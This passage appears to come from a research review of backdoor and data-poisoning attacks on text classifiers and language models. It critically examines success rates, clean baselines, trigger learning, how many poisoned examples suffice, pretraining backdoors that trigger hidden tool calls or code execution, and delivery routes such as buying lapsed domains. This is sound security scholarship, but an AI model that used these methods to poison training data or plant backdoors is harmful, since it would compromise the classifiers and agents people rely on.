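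For poetry on hate speech, the backdoored model mislabeled at least 1.49/11.45, or about 13%, of the posts that the clean model got right. The true share could be as high as 100% if the backdoored model also correctly labeled some posts that the clean one got wrong. The two rates do not show whether the models failed on the same posts, so they are very weak evidence about whether the backdoor works. A post-by-post comparison of the two models would show whether it does.

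The calculation also assumes that both rates come from the same triggered texts, but they may not. Five of the six success rates that Shen and colleagues give for models backdoored with the syntactic trigger match those in *Hidden Killer* to two decimal places, and the sixth is the misplaced accuracy figure. They probably copied these figures and took their own measurements only for the clean models, perhaps on slightly different paraphrases. Such a difference could eliminate a gap of 1.49 points, though it would hardly affect one of 72.

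The simple difference between the poisoned and clean models' success rates is still useful for measuring what an attacker gains by poisoning the data. If rewriting abuse as poetry got it past a filter trained on clean data nine times out of ten, an attacker would not need to plant a backdoor. The filter would be badly vulnerable to adversarial examples, and knowing where its training data came from would not help.

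### A second set of clean models

Clean models probably don't fail so often on restyled text, though. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, tested four triggers on BERT at a poisoning rate of 10%. To see how much a perfect defense could achieve, they also trained BERT on the same data with all the poisoned examples removed. This is in effect a clean model, although they did not present it as a correction to the success rate. The table shows the clean model's results beside those of the backdoored model. HSOL is the set of social media posts used in several of the newer experiments, and the style is biblical. The last column gives the similarity in meaning between the triggered texts and the originals, out of 100.

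| Trigger | Dataset | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | SST-2 | 12.28 | 100 | 87.72 | 92.97 |
| Rare words | HSOL | 7.81 | 99.84 | 92.03 | 97.03 |
| Rare words | AG's News | 0.89 | 100 | 99.11 | 98.95 |
| Fixed sentence | SST-2 | 15.35 | 100 | 84.65 | 83.78 |
| Fixed sentence | HSOL | 7.97 | 100 | 92.03 | 80.18 |
| Fixed sentence | AG's News | 0.54 | 100 | 99.46 | 91.57 |
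| Syntactic | SST-2 | 32.46 | 86.08 | 53.62 | 66.49 |
| Syntactic | HSOL | 7.72 | 98.23 | 90.51 | 40.22 |
| Syntactic | AG's News | 4.96 | 98.05 | 93.09 | 44.73 |
| Style | SST-2 | 29.02 | 77.30 | 48.28 | 59.42 |
| Style | HSOL | 3.78 | 70.39 | 66.61 | 66.02 |
| Style | AG's News | 5.01 | 82.22 | 77.21 | 65.85 |

For the syntactic trigger, the clean rates Cui and colleagues report are close to those of Shen and colleagues (32.46% against 25.46% on SST-2, and 4.96% against 6.02% on AG's News). For biblical style, the rates differ widely. Shen and colleagues report that clean BERT gave the target label to 79.98% of the restyled sentences in SST-2 and 83.27% of those in AG's News, while Cui and colleagues found 29.02% and 5.01%. Differences in training might explain a few points, but they are unlikely to explain the 78-point gap on AG's News.

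*Mind the Style of Text!* gives another reason to doubt the higher figure for news. Its adversarial experiment rewrote each news item up to 50 times in five styles, including biblical, and fooled clean BERT on 58.36% of items. According to Shen and colleagues, a single biblical rewrite makes clean BERT label 83.27% of the sports, business and science items "world". Those items make up three quarters of the test set, so if that is right, one rewrite would fool at least 62% of all items, more than the experiment fooled with up to 50.

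The 88.55% for poetry on hate speech, Shen and colleagues' most striking result, has no such direct check and is one of their least secure. Cui and colleagues used a different hate speech dataset and did not test poetry. On the forum posts, the adversarial experiment fooled clean BERT 51.25% of the time, but that figure covers harmless posts as well as hateful ones, and the rate for hateful posts alone could be much higher. A clean model may also miss many hateful posts before anyone rewrites them. Shen and colleagues do not report how many, so ordinary errors could account for part of their figure.

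The clean rates from Cui and colleagues support the second premise fairly well. The backdoor accounts for more than half of the success rate in all twelve rows. The premise is weakest on SST-2, where Cui and colleagues note that attacks "succeed" around 20% of the time without any poison. On the other two datasets, the clean rate stays below 8% for every trigger.

Clean-model baselines are still not a standard part of reporting attack success rates. The 2025 paper *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* defines attack success by the backdoored model's predictions alone. Unless a paper also gives a clean model's rate, readers can't subtract it, and BERT's clean rates are a poor substitute when the victim is a newer model. A stronger clean model would probably misclassify fewer clumsy paraphrases, leaving less to subtract. But it would still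 be counted as wrong on paraphrases that had changed the sentiment, and this would happen more often the more accurately it classified the new sentiment.

### Whether a rewritten text keeps its meaning

Cui and colleagues also directly measured how much rewriting changes a text's meaning. They used the Universal Sentence Encoder, which converts sentences into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. Texts with rare words inserted scored at least 92.97 for similarity to the originals, while syntactic paraphrases scored 66.49 on SST-2, 40.22 on HSOL and 44.73 on AG's News. In November 2026, *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* still described the syntactic trigger as preserving meaning, which is hard to reconcile with these scores.

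Cui and colleagues argue that ignoring changes in meaning leads researchers to overestimate how effective attacks are. That is right in principle, but similarity is a poor guide to the size of the overestimate. The syntactic paraphrases were least similar to the originals on HSOL and AG's News, where they rarely fooled the clean model, and most similar on SST-2, where they fooled it most often. If lost meaning were the main reason clean models were fooled, the least similar paraphrases should have fooled them most often.

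This is probably because some labels survive bad paraphrasing better than others. A badly paraphrased sports report is still recognizably about sports if the team names remain. *Mind the Style of Text!* suggests something similar about hate speech, where the label may depend on abusive words that are hard to paraphrase away. Sentiment, by contrast, can depend on a single "not". A similarity score therefore can't establish whether a paraphrase has changed the label.

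The attacker may still need the post to be intelligible. Someone who wants to insult people has achieved little if the insult is garbled when the post reaches them, even if the post's correct label is still "hateful".

In *BITE*, Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022) measure similarity of meaning and consistency of the label separately. Their attack works common words into a text, so that "I don't like this movie" becomes "I just really don't like this film", which keeps both its meaning and its label. They also argue that existing triggers are either too unnatural or too ineffective, and that this has led people to underestimate the danger.

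Both complaints can be true, because a published success rate can exaggerate one trigger's effect while another trigger works just as well without changing the text's meaning. Rare words already work this way in Cui and colleagues' results, with high similarity scores and differences of 88 to 99 points. The doubts about causation mainly concern triggers that rewrite the text.

### How researchers select for preserved accuracy

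*Hidden Killer* preserved clean accuracy partly because the researchers tuned the poisoning rate to keep the loss below 2%. *Mind the Style of Text!* allowed a loss of up to 3%. With biblical style as the trigger, its three models lost between 2.21 and 3.36 points on the sentiment and hate speech datasets, close to that limit.

A real attacker may not be able to tune the poisoning rate to the victim's model. Cui and colleagues point out that someone who releases a poisoned dataset does not know which model the victim will train or how. At best, the attacker could tune the rate on a similar model and hope that the result carries over. Cui and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results at several poisoning rates.

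In their own results at a fixed poisoning rate of 10%, the syntactic trigger lowered BERT's accuracy from 91.10% to 90.77% on SST-2 and from 96.02% to 95.49% on HSOL. On AG's News, accuracy fell from 94.24% to 90.63%, more than the rule in *Hidden Killer* would have allowed. But the model trained without the poisoned examples scored only 91.17% there, so the poison seems to explain about half a point of the loss. The tuning rule is a good reason not to rely on *Hidden Killer* alone for the claim that accuracy survives, but the claim still looks sound for BERT at this poisoning rate without that kind of tuning.

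Choosing a rare trigger also protects clean accuracy. Qi and colleagues picked the rarest of twenty sentence structures that their paraphrasing program could produce, which occurred in 0.01% of the SST-2 training set, or about one sentence in 6,920. With the most common structure, found in 32.16% of the sentences, accuracy on the validation data was 86.64%, compared with 90.35% for the rarest.

A test set from the same source will contain very few sentences with the rare structure, so clean accuracy can't show how the model classifies text from people who use that structure with no intent to trigger the backdoor. Sentences that open with a subordinate clause are common outside film reviews. A backdoored classifier might mislabel many of them if its owner used it on other kinds of text, and its accuracy on SST-2 wouldn't reveal these errors.

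### Longer texts

The texts in these experiments are mostly short. In *Hidden Killer*, film-review sentences average 19 words, posts in OLID average 25 and news items average 38. Messages in LingSpam, a spam detection dataset that Cui and colleagues used in a separate experiment, average 695 words.

For that experiment, they downloaded NeuBA and POR, two pre-trained versions of BERT in which other researchers had planted backdoors without knowing what the models would later classify. They fine-tuned both on clean data for four tasks and inserted one trigger into each test text. The last two columns give the attack success rate as a percentage.

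| Dataset | Average length in words | Training examples | NeuBA | POR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 19 | 6,920 | 73.40 | 68.95 |
| HSOL | 14 | 5,823 | 79.81 | 11.21 |
| AG's News | 38 | 108,000 | 2.05 | 1.26 |
| LingSpam | 695 | 2,604 | 0.98 | 0.24 |

Cui and colleagues attribute the failures on news and spam to longer texts and larger training sets. The experiment can't separate these causes from each other or from differences between the tasks. AG's News has fairly short texts but by far the most training examples, while LingSpam has the longest texts and the fewest examples. POR's low rate on HSOL fits neither explanation, since the posts are short and the dataset is small.

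Perhaps one inserted word has less influence among 695 others. When Cui and colleagues inserted three triggers instead of one, POR's success on LingSpam rose from 0.24% to 17.46%, but NeuBA's fell from 0.98% to 0.45%.

The experiment used inserted triggers and a much less informed attacker, so it doesn't show that the syntactic trigger would fail on long texts. A trigger that rewrites every sentence grows with the text, which may be why a writing-style trigger worked almost every time on long film reviews in the clean-label experiments. Still, spammers have an obvious motive to plant a backdoor, and their messages can be far longer than the texts used to measure the best-known success rates.

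## Why classifiers learn triggers and how many examples it takes

The argument's third premise is that models learn triggers from few examples. The experiments so far used between fifty poisoned reviews and nearly a third of a training set. Researchers chose those amounts, and smaller ones might also have worked. Only experiments can find the minimum, but how a classifier learns a trigger explains much of why the minimum varies.

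### Why a trigger is easy to learn

Training teaches a classifier to use features of the text that go with labels, and it learns a trigger in the same way as any other feature. In a poisoned training set, the trigger is unusually reliable because every example that contains it has the target label. Ordinary words are less reliable; plenty of bad reviews, for example, contain the word "good".

Naive Bayes, an old and simple kind of classifier, makes the effect easy to calculate. It treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. If class $c$ has $n_c$ training reviews and $n_{w,c}$ of them contain the word $w$, the classifier estimates

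$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{n_{w,c} + 1}{n_c + 2}$$

The added 1 and 2, known as add-one smoothing, keep the estimate above zero for a word that never occurs in one of the classes. When a new review contains $w$, the classifier multiplies the odds of "positive" by the ratio $P(w \mid \text{positive}) / P(w \mid \text{negative})$.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative reviews, and an attacker adds 100 more that contain a made-up word and are labeled positive. The word then multiplies the odds of "positive" by

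$$\frac{101/5102}{1/5002} \approx 99$$

If the rest of a review makes "negative" 50 times as likely as "positive", adding the trigger makes "positive" about twice as likely as "negative".

More honest data might seem to dilute the poison. But with ten times as many clean reviews the factor is (101/50,102)/(1/50,002), or about 101. Reviews without the word are no evidence about what the word means, so adding more of them changes almost nothing. Honest reviews that do contain the word make a big difference:

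| Clean reviews in each class | Of these, reviews containing the word | Poisoned reviews | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 100 | 101 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 100 | 17 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 100 | 3 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 100 | 1.2 |

A hundred poisoned reviews therefore keep their effect as the dataset grows only if the trigger almost never appears in ordinary text. If one in a thousand unpoisoned reviews contains the trigger, making the dataset ten times larger cuts the factor from 17 to 3.

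This example illustrates the idea, but it isn't evidence about neural networks, which adjust all their weights together instead of counting words one at a time. The difference matters in clean-label attacks, where the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that are already correctly labeled. If the attacker adds it to 100 positive reviews, naive Bayes still gives a factor of 101, but keeping the labels correct makes an attack on a neural network much harder.

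Logistic regression, which amounts to a neural network with a single layer, shows why. Let $p$ be the probability that the model currently gives the target label for a poisoned example, and let $w$ now stand for the weight on the trigger. The loss is $L = -\log p$, and the example pushes the weight up in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = 1 - p$$

A correctly labeled positive review might already have $p = 0.95$, so it pushes the trigger's weight by only 0.05. A negative review falsely labeled positive might have $p = 0.05$ and push the weight by 0.95, which is 19 times as much. The gap narrows as training goes on, but the trigger's weight still changes little when the rest of the review already predicts the label.

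### Rare and common sentence structures

*Hidden Killer* offers some evidence that rarity matters in a real network. Qi and colleagues attacked BERT on the SST-2 film-review sentences, using six sentence structures as triggers, and measured success on their validation data.

| Share of training sentences with the structure | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 32.16% | 88.90 |
| 17.20% | 94.23 |
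| 5.60% | 95.01 |
| 1.40% | 95.37 |
| 0.02% | 95.80 |
| 0.01% | 96.94 |

The attack worked better with rarer structures, but two thirds of the improvement came from the first step, from a structure found in a third of the sentences to one found in a sixth. The success rate rose by less than two points as the structure's frequency fell from 5.60% to 0.01%. Two points are eight or nine sentences if about half of the 872 sentences in the validation set are negative.

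The first row is the most surprising. Because that structure is so common, naive Bayes would give a factor of only about 1.6, even though the attacker controls a fifth of the training set. That would flip few reviews, but BERT mislabeled 88.90% of the reviews. A clean model would have mislabeled some of these too, but probably not most. BERT may have learned something more specific than the structure, such as the stilted wording that the paraphrasing program leaves behind, which ordinary sentences with the same structure lack. If so, part of the apparent effect of syntax in these experiments comes from that program's style.

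*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) gives clearer evidence that a model may learn a different trigger from the one the attacker intended. The classifier in these experiments detects prompt injections, messages that try to override a language model's instructions. The trigger was a citation of one section of one internet standard, in the form "per RFC" followed by numbers. The backdoored model, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, responded to citations of any RFC 96% of the time on average, but to similar citations of other kinds of standard only 17% of the time. It had evidently learned the rare token "RFC" rather than the full citation. Llama 3.2 1B, trained with the same trigger, learned the opening word "per" and reacted to almost any prefix that began with it. In both cases, part of the trigger predicted the label perfectly in the training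 data, so the model did not need to learn the rest.

### Planted and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that the data alone cannot distinguish a backdoor trigger from any other predictive feature. Working with images, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on the result tended to classify other things as cats when a hat was added. The poisoned dataset was still plausible, since a cat can wear a hat. They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model trained on the unaltered ImageNet classify the picture as a tennis ball, whatever else it showed.

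*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports the same thing more widely, describing natural counterparts to most of the known kinds of planted image backdoor, including some in models that others had trained on clean data and put online. A text classifier could also learn such a trigger without an attacker. If every training review that mentions a certain director happens to be favorable, the director's name will push the prediction towards "positive".

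Khaddaj and colleagues make the comparison precise. A feature $\phi$ is a function that returns 1 if an input has some property and 0 if it doesn't, so "contains the trigger" is a feature in the same sense as "contains cat ears". Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with the feature after training on data with exactly $k$ other such examples. Higher output means that the model favors the example's given label more strongly. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

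$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

An effective trigger makes $g_\phi$ rise steeply at small $k$, but so does any other distinctive feature, such as the appearance of a rare dog breed. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every backdoor detection method must assume something about the clean data or the attack, and that an attack that violates a method's assumption will evade that method.

The argument assumes no other information, but people who check training data usually have some. A careful reader needs no theory of features to see that a hateful post labeled "acceptable" is mislabeled, whatever words it contains. The argument is therefore strongest for clean-label attacks like the one with the hats, which contain no false labels to find. It also shows a limit of provenance. A record of where ImageNet came from would not help with the tennis ball, because no attacker put it there.

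In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), Manoj and Blum measure how much room a family of classifiers has for planted features. Their measure, memorization capacity, is roughly the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a classifier can memorize on top of the real task. A set is irrelevant if ordinary data practically never falls into it. They prove that a backdoor attack exists if the capacity for sets of triggered inputs is above zero, and that a capacity of at least $k$ allows $k$ attacks with different triggers at once. If the capacity is zero, no attack can succeed under their definition.

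A spam filter that scores every word has spare capacity that an attacker can use. A made-up word appears in no ordinary mail, so the attacker can push its score anywhere without changing how the filter treats honest messages. A filter restricted to a few hundred common words, all of which it needs to recognize spam, would have much less spare capacity. Large neural networks have far more adjustable weights than any one classification task needs, so it is unsurprising that they can contain backdoors without losing accuracy. However, knowing that a backdoor can exist is little help in estimating how many poisoned examples it takes to create one.

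### How many examples a text classifier needs

Experiments that vary only the number of poisoned examples give the most direct evidence. Dai and Chen needed about 200 poisoned reviews among 10,000 for consistently high success. Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, used a rare nonsense word as the trigger and trained BERT on much larger datasets, including a version of SST-2 with 60,614 training examples and MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Lelle's prompt-injection classifier had only 546 clean training examples.

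| Work | Model | Clean training examples | Attack | Poisoned examples | Share of training set | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Chen | LSTM | 10,000 | Dirty-label | 50 | 0.5% | 58–78 |
| Dai and Chen | LSTM | 10,000 | Dirty-label | 200 | 2% | 97–98 |
| Gupta and Krishna | BERT | 60,614 | Dirty-label | under 300 | under 0.5% | 100 |
| Gupta and Krishna | BERT | 392,702 | Dirty-label | under 300 | under 0.08% | 100 |
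| Gupta and Krishna | BERT | 60,614 | Clean-label | about 3,000 | about 5% | 100 |
| Gupta and Krishna | BERT | 392,702 | Clean-label | 1,500 | 0.4% | 100 |
| Lelle | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 546 | Dirty-label | 25 | 4% | 100 |

In the dirty-label rows, the shares vary by a factor of more than fifty, while the counts range from about two dozen to about three hundred. MNLI has more than six times as many examples as SST-2, yet fewer than 300 false labels were enough for both. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the tasks differ and "fewer than 300" is an upper limit, but it is consistent with the arithmetic for a trigger that never occurs in unpoisoned text.

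The 20% and 30% poisoning rates in *Hidden Killer* may be higher than syntactic triggers need. Qi and colleagues tuned the rates for high success, and the syntactic triggers in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* worked at a rate of only 1%. Qi and colleagues suspected that their trigger needs more data because sentence structure is a more abstract feature than a word, which may still be true.

Lelle also shows that a backdoor can appear abruptly as poisoned examples are added. With ten poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 1.7% of the time, the same as for a clean model. Over three training runs, the success rate averaged 31.1% with 15 examples, 72.8% with 20, and 93.9% with 24. The test used only 60 injection prompts, so each prompt accounts for 1.7 percentage points, and results near the middle of the range varied a lot from run to run. Training lasted 200 steps of 16 examples, or between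 five and six passes through the data, so each poisoned example appeared five or six times.

The number of examples needed also depended on the trigger and the training settings. With 25 examples, a longer trigger made of common English words had an average success rate of 79.4%, compared with 100% for the RFC citation. Lelle trained the classifiers with LoRA, where a setting called the rank controls how many added weights are trained. Halving the rank from 16 to 8 cut the average success rate with 25 examples from 100% to 52.8%, while accuracy on ordinary prompts barely changed. This fits the idea that backdoors use up spare capacity, though Lelle did not measure capacity in Manoj and Blum's sense.

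### The price of correct labels

Clean-label attacks need more poisoned examples, as the logistic example predicts. Gupta and Krishna needed about ten times as many correctly labeled examples as falsely labeled ones on SST-2, and at least five times as many on MNLI. On the Enron email dataset, the plain clean-label attack took more than 10,000 examples to succeed almost every time. That much poison upset the balance between spam and legitimate messages, which cut the spam filter's accuracy on ordinary mail from 99.4% to 52.5% and made it unusable.

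An attacker can need fewer examples by choosing ones that the model finds hard. If the text alone gives the model little reason to predict the correct label, the model learns to rely more on the trigger. Gupta and Krishna produced such examples by swapping words until a separate model misclassified a text whose label was supposedly still correct. In one case they changed "extravagant confidence" to "extreme confidence" in a sentence labeled positive, and the model's prediction flipped to negative. With texts like these, the attack needed as little as a fifth of the usual number of clean-label examples. Some of these examples may not be clean, however, because a word swap can change the sentiment and make the label wrong. In the style-transfer experiments described earlier, about half of the rewrites that fooled a model had changed the sentiment, though word swaps may do so less often.

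In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy avoid that problem by using hard examples that already exist. They trained a stand-in model on the victim's dataset and put the trigger into the target-class texts to which this model assigned the lowest probability of being in that class. At a poisoning rate of 2%, which is about 138 sentences of SST-2 or 450 long film reviews, this raised the average success rate from 42.2% to 67.7% over 48 combinations of model, dataset and trigger. For BERT on the long reviews, with an inserted word as the trigger, the success rate rose from 6.5% to 93.9%.

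The average gain is somewhat inflated. In six of the 48 combinations, random selection had no success, and accuracy on ordinary text was exactly 86.0% in five of them and 49.9% in the sixth. A repeated figure usually means that training failed and the model gave every text the same label. Without those six, the average still rises from about 48% to 68%. The method also requires the attacker to read the whole training set, which is easy with a public dataset but much harder with a company's private one.

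### Whether the number or the share matters

The number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor a large language model (LLM) stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which reports the largest experiments of this kind at the time. A larger dataset is therefore not necessarily safer, although most papers on backdoors report a poisoning rate, which suggests that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data.

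The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a common rule of thumb, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

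Souly and colleagues measured the attack by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, since text at that level has visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the backdoor appeared at similar stages of training in every size of model.

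In a second set of experiments, the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and resumed its training from the halfway point with poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the poisoning rate. But packing many poisoned examples into a single training step made each of them less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the trigger.

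Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to classification because the model has two possible responses, refusing or complying. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Increasing the harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. They got the same result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

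This result may not carry over to classifiers. For every poisoned request, Souly and colleagues added one harmful request without the trigger, which the model had to refuse. They increased only the number of unrelated, harmless instructions, by a factor of 100. In a sentiment classifier, adding clean data also adds negative reviews labeled negative, which are direct evidence against the attacker's false labels. The comparison between SST-2 and MNLI suggests that a rare trigger survives this too, but the fine-tuning experiments did not test it.

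The figure of 250 documents should not be carried over to classifiers either. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens, whereas 300 film-review sentences of 19 words total fewer than 6,000 words. Producing gibberish is also an easy behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours may take more data. They measured the pretraining backdoors before the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, and in their additional tests the backdoors did not survive that training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that their largest model was much smaller than the leading models, and that the result does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complicated data-stealing routine in one of those.

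### Replications and challenges in 2026

*SilentCall* (2026) supports the main finding but reports a very different number of poisoned examples needed. It studies agents, language models that act by calling software tools, and its backdoor triggers a hidden tool call. The 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A run was successful if the attack worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when 750 would have been almost half of the data, and success became common at around 1,000. The share of poisoned examples had no consistent effect on whether the attack succeeded, but it did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models made the hidden call on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger.

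In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), the attacker tries to make a model leak its private training data. With 100 poisoned examples, the share of data that the attacker could recover almost word for word stayed between about 6% and 7.5% as the fine-tuning set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. This is consistent with the number of poisoned examples needed staying constant as the fine-tuning set grows, but the effect is modest and was tested over only a fourfold range.

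The strongest challenge comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining data of Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then used clean data to train the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was designed to make an agent download and run the attacker's program, but with 250 poisoned documents, the finished agents of all three sizes never did so.

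Their results with 50,000 poisoned documents are harder to reconcile with the idea that the number needed is constant. They trained each size of model on a different amount of text, as Souly and colleagues had done, and used a rare string as the trigger. They let each agent try every prompt 32 times and counted a success if any attempt ran the attacker's command. By that generous measure, the attack succeeded on 0.6% of prompts with the smallest model, 20.8% with the middle one and 0.8% with the largest. If only the number of poisoned documents mattered, the three figures should be similar. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and runs of the same design can differ widely. In the main experiments with the largest model, which used about ten times as much poisoned data, three runs gave results from 3.8% to 20.0%.

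These experiments support counting poisoned examples instead of quoting a percentage, at least for triggers that ordinary text doesn't contain, but they don't support a universal count. The number was 25 for a small prompt-injection classifier, 250 long documents for gibberish, and at least 750 for a hidden tool call. For a downloaded program, 250 documents had no effect after clean training. A text classifier needs relatively few poisoned examples because the attacker only has to change one label.

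### Whether stronger models learn triggers more easily

Qi and colleagues predicted that more powerful models might be more susceptible, based on how well each victim model could tell paraphrased sentences from originals. But they had already poisoned those models with the same kind of paraphrase, so BERT's better score could be a result of the backdoor rather than the reason BERT learned it. Running the test on clean models would have shown which explanation was right.

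Comparing attack success rates among heavily poisoned models reveals little, since nearly all of them are close to 100%. Experiments are more informative when they use so few poisoned examples that some models fail to learn the trigger. Lelle did this with two sizes of Qwen 2.5. Five poisoned examples had no effect on the 1.5-billion-parameter model but gave a 58% success rate on the 7-billion-parameter model. The attack reached its maximum success rate by 15 examples on the larger model and needed about 25 on the smaller one.

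Hu and colleagues also found that larger models were more susceptible when they trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The trigger was a folder name that could occur naturally in a user's request. On a single attempt, the attack worked 0.7% of the time on the model with 0.6 billion weights, 10.9% on the one with 1.7 billion and 50.9% on the one with 4 billion. Souly and colleagues cite *Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) by Bowen and colleagues, which also concludes that larger models are more susceptible. In Souly and colleagues' own main experiments, larger models read more clean text but still learned the trigger from the same number of poisoned documents, which could mean that their better learning makes up for the poison being more diluted.

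The results are different for clean-label attacks on classifiers. The table averages the twelve results that Kirci and Gursoy give for each model, at a poisoning rate of 2%. RoBERTa is a version of BERT with more thorough pretraining, and DistilBERT is a smaller one.

| Model | Average success, random examples (%) | Average success, hard examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 58 | 61 |
| DistilBERT | 49 | 76 |
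| BERT | 42 | 72 |
| RoBERTa | 19 | 61 |

With randomly chosen examples, the weakest model was the most susceptible and the strongest was the least. Excluding failed training runs raises RoBERTa's low figure, but only to 29%. Strong models are probably less susceptible because they can already classify a positive review correctly from its text, so learning the trigger improves their predictions less than it improves the LSTM's. Using hard examples removes most of this resistance. The prediction by Qi and colleagues therefore seems to hold for dirty-label attacks on larger language models, where learning the trigger helps the model fit the false label, but not for text classifiers in general.

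## How poisoned data and models could reach a user

A few hundred poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor in a text classifier, but the attacker still has to get them into someone else's training data or get someone to download a backdoored model. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out that a large body of research assumes the attacker can already modify the training set, and they ask whether anyone could do so in practice. Whether an attacker can reach a victim depends on what the attacker releases and where the victim gets data and models.

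### Three kinds of release

Cui and colleagues distinguish attackers who release a dataset, a pre-trained model or a fine-tuned model.

| The attacker releases | The attacker controls | The attacker knows | The user can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A labeled dataset | The texts and labels | The task, but not the user's model or training settings | Every text and label |
| A pre-trained model | The weights and the pre-training | Nothing about the user's task | The weights and the model's behavior |
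| A fine-tuned model | The weights, the training data and the training | The task, and sometimes the user's own dataset | The weights and the model's behavior |

An attacker who releases a poisoned dataset risks detection if the poisoning rate is high, because the user can read the data before training. In *Hidden Killer*, a fifth of the SST-2 training sentences were poisoned, so a user who read twenty at random would see about four poisoned ones. An attacker who releases a trained model does not face this risk, because the user never sees the training data. Poisoning rates of 20% to 30% are therefore much more plausible for a released model than for a released dataset.

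Attackers who release a pre-trained model don't know what labels the user will choose. NeuBA and POR, the two poisoned versions of BERT described earlier, give triggered text a distinctive internal representation. The user's fine-tuning then happens to link that representation to one of the labels. Cui and colleagues had to run each trigger through the fine-tuned classifier to find out which label it produced, and a real attacker would need to do the same.

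An attacker has the most control when the user downloads a model that is already fine-tuned. Cui and colleagues tested six attacks of this kind, and all six succeeded at least 90% of the time on SST-2 when the user deployed the model as downloaded. After fine-tuning on clean data from IMDB, a larger set of long film reviews, the success rates of three attacks fell to between 10% and 21%, though another still succeeded 92.72% of the time.

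Cui and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on a larger dataset erases most of these backdoors, but their results on abusive posts don't fit that explanation. Five of the six backdoors planted with HSOL still worked at least 97% of the time after clean training on OLID, which is twice as large. Clean training on the smaller HSOL cut the success rate of one backdoor planted with OLID to 3.86%. IMDB reviews are also about twelve times as long as SST-2 sentences, which may have weakened the triggers there.

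### Routes into training data

Many classifiers learn from labels that hired or volunteer annotators supply. A dishonest annotator usually controls the labels but not the texts, so the trigger would have to be something that already occurs in the texts, such as a name or a subject. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 139 practitioners. One respondent described a partner company's employees who felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labeling. The respondent mentioned no trigger, but the account shows that people with legitimate access may have a motive to sabotage the labeling.

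User feedback gives outsiders more control. A mail service that retrains its spam filter on "not spam" reports is taking labels from anyone with an account. A spammer with enough accounts can send messages to them and falsely report those messages as "not spam". The spammer also writes messages that the retrained filter will have to classify. A backdoor needs only this access to the training data and the filter's later inputs, so the spammer doesn't have to break into the provider's systems.

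Maintainers publish some datasets as lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, because the content is too large or legally awkward to distribute as files. Users then download the content themselves. If the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and decide what later users will download. Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets, all of which paired images with names or captions, and found that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They bought a few lapsed domains for each dataset, served no images from them, and logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

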